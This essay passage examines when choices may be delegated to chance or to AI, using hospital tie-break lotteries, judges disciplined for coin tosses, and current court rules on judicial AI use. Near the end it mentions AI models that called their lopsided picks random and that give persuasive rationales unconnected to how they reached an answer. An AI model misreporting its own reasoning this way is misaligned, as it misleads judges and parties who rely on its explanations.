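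On this view, a hospital's rule to draw lots between patients who tie on its criteria is an original decision, and a computer that runs the draw only carries it out. But if the doctor has no rule and asks a chatbot which man should live, the chatbot is not applying anyone's decision about ties. It may decide by itself which differences count, and nobody has agreed to answer for that. Even if nobody wronged Shaw, his sister needs to be able to check that, which is easier when people wrote down the rule beforehand.

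Susienka's objection is about more than having someone to blame. She argues that a person facing a life-changing decision deserves to have it made and communicated by someone who understands what is at stake, even if an AI would reach the same answer as an expert. A doctor's relationship with her patients gives her duties of care, and outsourcing the decision can fail to show them respect.

The argument need not rule out lotteries, even though a coin does not understand what is at stake either. The doctor can still read both files, recognise that neither man's claim is stronger, arrange the draw and tell the family herself. She then bears the weight of the decision, although she does not select the winner. Susienka is also concerned mainly with decisions that leave time for thought, and a triage doctor may have very little.

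Her second worry is that people who outsource moral judgements weaken their own ability to make them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised this worry in 2014, calling it moral deskilling. Danaher includes it among the drawbacks of delegation. He argues that people who seldom work out what is right may become worse at it, and may then hand over choices that are not tragic. He offers no measurements of how much practice people need or how quickly the ability fades. A study could ask doctors to judge difficult cases without help before and after a year of using an AI, and compare them with doctors who had not used one.

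A doctor who tosses a coin to break an exact tie probably loses little practice in moral judgment. Most of the skill lies in finding out whether the patients' claims are equal, and she has already done that. She would lose more practice if she let an AI decide whether the claims were equal.

### One agreed draw, or no more looking for reasons

Much therefore depends on when the doctor hands over the choice, as two hypothetical doctors show. Dr Lane works in a hospital that has published its criteria and requires a draw when patients tie. She checks both files, orders the missing blood test and asks a colleague to confirm the tie. The hospital then runs one recorded draw. Dr Moss finds these cases upsetting, so whenever one looks difficult, she pastes the files into an AI system and follows its answer.

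Suppose Dr Lane and Dr Moss each see twenty difficult cases a year, and careful work would show that three are exact ties and that one patient has a stronger claim in the other seventeen. Dr Lane hands over only the three ties, while Dr Moss hands over all twenty cases. If her system did no better than a coin, the patient with the stronger claim would lose in eight or nine of the seventeen. A good AI might do much better, but Dr Moss would not know, because she has stopped looking for the reasons she could check it against.

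Danaher's theory does not separate the two doctors as sharply as it should. In *The Case for Outsourcing Morality to AI*, a 2023 essay for WIRED, he counts choices between "morally equal or close-to-equally-weighted actions" as tragic. In the longer paper, he also says it may be enough that a choice seems tragic or that people are uncertain which value matters more. That may explain why they feel torn, but it is a poor test of when to delegate, because a choice can seem balanced to someone who has not examined it. Danaher does require careful discussion before anyone hands over a choice, and Dr Moss would fail that requirement.

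Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, makes a different distinction, between equal options and options that are on a par. People may pick at random between equal options, but Kozlovski follows Chang in asking them to commit themselves when options are on a par. On this view, someone who lets an AI choose between a career in music and one in accounting gives up the chance to write her own life story. The argument suits choices about one's own life better than choices between two patients, whose treatment should not depend on the doctor's wish to express herself. But Kozlovski also applies it to societies, which may have to decide whether to help the worst off or those who would benefit most. A hospital makes that kind of commitment when it writes its criteria, and Dr Lane can help debate them before any patient arrives.

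Dr Lane may reasonably feel relieved that she did not have to name the man who would die. The hospital could encourage this relief by telling staff that they are not at fault when a patient who loses the draw dies. She still owes Shaw's sister an honest account of the tie and the draw, and she has to report any mistake she later finds. Dr Moss may feel just as relieved, but if the sister asks whether anyone looked for a difference between the two men, Dr Moss cannot say that she did.

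## Judges who tossed coins: when the duty to decide cannot be handed over

Dr Lane could leave the last step to a draw because her hospital's rules required one. Judges seldom have such a rule. In *Randomization in Adjudication* (2009), the legal scholar Adam Samaha ranks flipping a coin to decide a case "among the most serious forms of judicial misconduct". About once a decade an American judge does it openly, and the bodies that discipline judges always condemn it.

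### Twenty days or thirty

In the early 1980s Alan Friess, a criminal court judge in New York City, had to sentence a repeat offender in a pickpocketing case. According to Time magazine, he offered the defendant a coin toss, heads for 30 days in jail and tails for 20. The coin came up tails. New York's Commission on Judicial Conduct barred Friess from judicial office. Samaha quotes the commission as saying that "a court of law is not a game of chance" and that the public is entitled to reasoned decisions.

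The year before the toss, Friess had received a formal censure for inviting a murder suspect, whom he had released without bail, to stay overnight with him and his girlfriend. The ban therefore does not reliably show how severely a judge would be punished for a coin toss alone.

The defendant had grounds for complaint even though he accepted the toss and got the shorter term. Hill and Shaw both needed the same single dose, so one of them had to go without, but nobody else had a claim to the extra ten days the defendant stood to spend in jail. The state needs a reason for each day it locks a person up. If Friess had a good reason for the last ten days, he should have imposed them, and if not, the sentence should have been 20 days.

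### A child's holiday

James Michael Shull, a family judge in Virginia, tossed a coin twice in open court to settle a dispute between two parents over who would have the better part of their child's holiday. Keenan (2007) gives the state supreme court's account of the case in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*.

Shull first said that he had wanted to push the parents to agree by showing them that his own award would be "as random as a coin toss". He added that neither parent had objected. He later conceded that the toss was wrong. His first defence would have been fair if he had only warned the parents, because people who expect little from a judge may try harder to agree, but he carried out the threat. The second defence is weak because parents may not feel free to object to a judge who is about to rule on their child.

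The court held that a coin toss "suggests that courts do not decide cases on their merits". It thought this would make it harder for the parents to accept the ruling and for the public to respect the courts.

Shull faced two other charges, both from another case. A woman without a lawyer had asked him to extend a protective order against her husband. Shull knew she had spent time in a mental hospital after harming herself. He twice made her lower her trousers in the courtroom to inspect a wound on her thigh, and he telephoned a hospital during a recess to check her story without involving either side. Keenan calls his treatment of her "even more egregious" than the coin toss. In 2004 the disciplinary commission had already questioned him about demeaning remarks to people in his court.

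The court could only censure Shull or remove him, and it removed him. He was the second judge to lose office this way since Virginia created the commission in 1971. Given his record, the court might have removed him even if he had never tossed a coin.

A Michigan case is a better test of the coin toss. A father and two grandparents disagreed about who would have the children on Christmas Eve and who on Christmas Day. Judge Helen Brown urged them to agree, but they could not. She found their arguments "equally compelling" and tossed a coin, which gave the father Christmas Eve. In 2003 the state's highest court censured her. She also faced a charge about her involvement with a charity, so even this case does not completely isolate the coin toss. Samaha finds nothing irrational in the toss, since Brown had looked for a difference between the arguments and found none.

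He thinks much of the hostility is about public relations. In 1976 Louisiana's highest court sanctioned a judge for appearing to decide guilt by a coin flip, regardless of how he had actually reached the verdict. Concern for appearances explains that sanction, but it is an awkward basis for a rule because it gives judges a reason to hide an arbitrary choice.

A better explanation is that Brown had no authority to decide by chance. The parties had come to her for a ruling based on law and evidence, and the law often has a rule for cases where the evidence is even. In an ordinary civil suit, the claimant must show that his version is more likely than not, so he loses if the two sides are exactly balanced. No such burden of proof decides who gets Christmas Eve, but that did not entitle the judge to toss a coin.

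### Draws that the law prescribes

Courts have no general objection to chance. A federal judge took seriously the complaint that the Vietnam draft lottery had not been random enough. In some states, courts may divide jointly owned land into plots of roughly equal value and assign them by lot. Samaha considers this the one exception to judges' refusal to settle the substance of a case by chance. It is a mild exception, since the owners can trade plots afterwards.

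Virginia itself uses lots for tied elections. In January 2018 officials drew a name from a bowl to fill a seat in its House of Delegates, after a recount and a court ruling on one disputed ballot left two candidates tied. The officials may well have preferred one candidate, but their role required them to ignore that preference, whereas Shull had a duty as a judge to form a judgement and explain it.

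| Draw | Who authorised it | Had the reasons run out? | Did the official owe reasons for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friess's toss over a jail term | The judge | No, since the shorter term needed less justification | Yes |
| Shull's toss over a holiday | The judge | Nobody established that | Yes |
| Brown's toss over Christmas | The judge | Apparently | Yes |
| Plots of shared land | State law | Yes, once the plots were equal in value | Only for dividing the land fairly |
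| Virginia's tied election | State law | Yes, after the votes were counted | No |

The courts' own use of chance is harder to reconcile with their condemnation of Brown. Most American courts assign cases to judges at random, hundreds of thousands of times a year. Suppose a court has ten judges, and six of them would have given the father Christmas Eve. Random assignment then gives him a 60 per cent chance, so the court is running a lottery weighted by its judges' leanings. Samaha accepts that this randomizes the results of some cases.

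He defends the practice on other grounds. Good judges are scarce, and a draw shares them fairly among the people who need them. It also respects the mix of judges that elected politicians chose to appoint, and it lets researchers compare how different judges decide similar cases. He is less sure about the ban on judges tossing coins to reach their own rulings, though he thinks it may be the best rule for fallible judges who must convince the public.

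The loser also gets more when a draw assigns the judge than when a coin toss decides the case. The judge selected must still hear the grandparents, weigh what they say and give reasons that they can appeal against. After her toss, Brown could tell them only that the coin had favoured the father.

### When reasoning costs more than it is worth

In *Random Justice*, the legal scholar Neil Duxbury argues that lawyers undervalue lotteries. He thinks resistance to them reveals a common belief that the legal process matters more than the outcome. A 1999 review of the book in Times Higher Education, *Play the lottery, win a million pounds or a legal ruling*, gives the example of a custody case. The mother has a demanding career and a splendid house near a good school, but sometimes gets on badly with her teenage daughter. The father works part-time, lives modestly and gets on well with the daughter,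 who has no clear preference. The usual test, the child's best interests, cannot settle the case because the two homes offer such different benefits.

More argument might then take months and end in reasons that half the profession would dispute. Duxbury suggests that drawing lots may be the cheapest and most impartial way to decide such cases. Elster had made a similar argument about custody disputes in which the judge cannot tell who would be the better parent and delay will probably hurt the child.

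This is a serious argument for changing the law, but it does not excuse a judge who acts before the law has changed. A legislature could let family courts draw lots after a full hearing, and could require the judge to record why the evidence favored neither parent. Under such a law, Brown would have done nothing wrong, but Friess still would have, because the extra days in jail needed their own justification. Even with a statute, judges might declare ties too early to reduce their caseloads. A lottery also excludes good reasons, as Stone accepts, and finding those reasons is the purpose of a trial.

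Judges can also break ties without using chance. Samaha (2010), in *On Law's Tiebreakers*, compares random tie-breakers with those that rely on a morally relevant factor and those that count a factor a second time. A judge who prefers parents to grandparents in a tie might be relying on something relevant. A judge who weighs the father's larger house in the main comparison and then uses it again to break the tie counts it twice. Both judges can give respectable written reasons, but the second may have treated the grandparents less fairly than a coin toss would have.

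### Rules for judges who consult AI

If Brown had given both sides' arguments to a chatbot and followed its answer, no law would have authorised this either, and she would still have owed the family her own decision. She would also have lost the coin's one clear advantage, which is that everybody knows the odds.

The European Union's AI Act does not forbid judges to use AI, but according to its preamble, a human must make the final decision. The Act classes systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case, but it excludes purely administrative tools. According to an annual report from the Council of Europe, the duties for high-risk systems, first planned for mid-2026, will now start in December 2027. They include assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights.

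England and Wales has stricter rules about the decision itself. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) says that AI will support judges' decisions without replacing them. *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (Scottish Legal News, 2026) reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. A judge who let a chatbot break a tie would violate this restriction, because choosing between balanced options is an exercise of discretion.

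Under the same statement, the judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and "remains fully accountable" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Pilot projects have tried AI for tasks such as transcribing, summarising and building chronologies.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which is still in force, gives more detailed advice. Judges must read the underlying documents themselves and are personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name. The guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis, on the grounds that public chatbots do not reason convincingly. That argument weakens as models improve, but the ban on letting AI determine outcomes doesn't depend on it, because a chatbot that reasoned well would still not hold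 the judge's office.

The guidance also says that judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. This is reasonable for a chronology that the judge has checked. But if a judge broke the rules and let a chatbot choose, the losing side might never find out. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe would require courts to be open about using generative AI to draft decisions. The guidelines also say that AI output is never binding and that everyone must have access to a human judge.

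### Two judgments with invented authorities

In 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, blocked a state law that restricted diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. He later told a senator that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an earlier order in the case. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that Wingate's orders contained invented parties and quotations and cited a case that did not exist. On 22 October 2026 an appeal court set aside his injunction and reassigned the case to another judge.

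A Quebec judge also used AI to write a judgment that cited fake cases, according to a newspaper report in March 2026. The lawyer Kyla Lee describes how the province's courts responded in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026). Their joint guidelines let judges use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to analyse facts, assess credibility, determine an outcome or draft the reasons.

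Invented cases are easy to expose because anyone can look them up, but they do not prove that the AI chose the winner. The judge may have decided the case himself and used AI only to write the reasons. It is harder to catch a judge who lets AI choose the winner and then publishes a judgment in which every citation is real. The Quebec rule covers both situations by keeping AI out of the reasons as well as the result.

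### Reasons written afterwards

A defender of Shull could compare him with a judge who finds two options balanced, silently picks one and then writes an opinion explaining why it was right. Nobody disciplines that judge, although Shull at least let the parents see how he had decided. Such judges may not be rare. Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice* reports research suggesting that judges' decisions are often as arbitrary as a coin flip. It also mentions a 2011 study in which judges were more lenient after food breaks, though critics have replied that the order of the cases was not random.

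The defender is partly right, because written reasons normally tell the parties how the judge reached the decision, and reasons made up afterwards misinform them. But reasons also have to justify the result, and they can do that even if the judge wrote them afterwards. A judge who decides on instinct may find while writing that the argument fails, and change her mind. If she keeps her decision, an appeal court can test her reasons against the evidence.

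In an exact tie, reasons written after the decision fail at both tasks. A judge who picks the father for Christmas Eve and then writes that his case was stronger misdescribes how she decided and tells the grandparents something false about their claim. Brown had no authority to toss a coin, but she was more honest than that judge. A system that punishes Brown while the other judge goes undetected is punishing the lesser fault.

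Both judges had an alternative to tossing a coin or giving a false explanation. A judge can write that the arguments are balanced, explain why, and apply a tie-breaker that she is prepared to defend. She could, for example, alternate Christmas Eve between the father and the grandparents, starting with the father. She may have to admit that she had little reason to start with him, but both sides would know how much of the decision rested on reasons, and they would get equal turns over two years.

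A written rationale from an AI usually repeats the silent judge's fault of hiding how the decision was made. If the chatbot answers "the father" and adds three persuasive paragraphs, they may have as little to do with how it reached that answer as the explanations from models that called their lopsided picks random. A judge who signs them adds a second misstatement by presenting them as her own reasons. She also loses the chance to discover a flaw in her decision while struggling to write it up herself.

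The AI's rationale can help the judge if it draws her attention to something she had missed, such as a school concert on Christmas Eve that the children want their grandparents to attend. She can check this in the evidence and decide for herself how much it matters. If it persuades her, the reason becomes her own, because she can defend it without mentioning the AI.

When the chatbot's judgment for the father offers nothing new to check, she can ask it for the best judgment in favour of the grandparents. If the second judgment reads just as well, the first gave her no reason to prefer the father.
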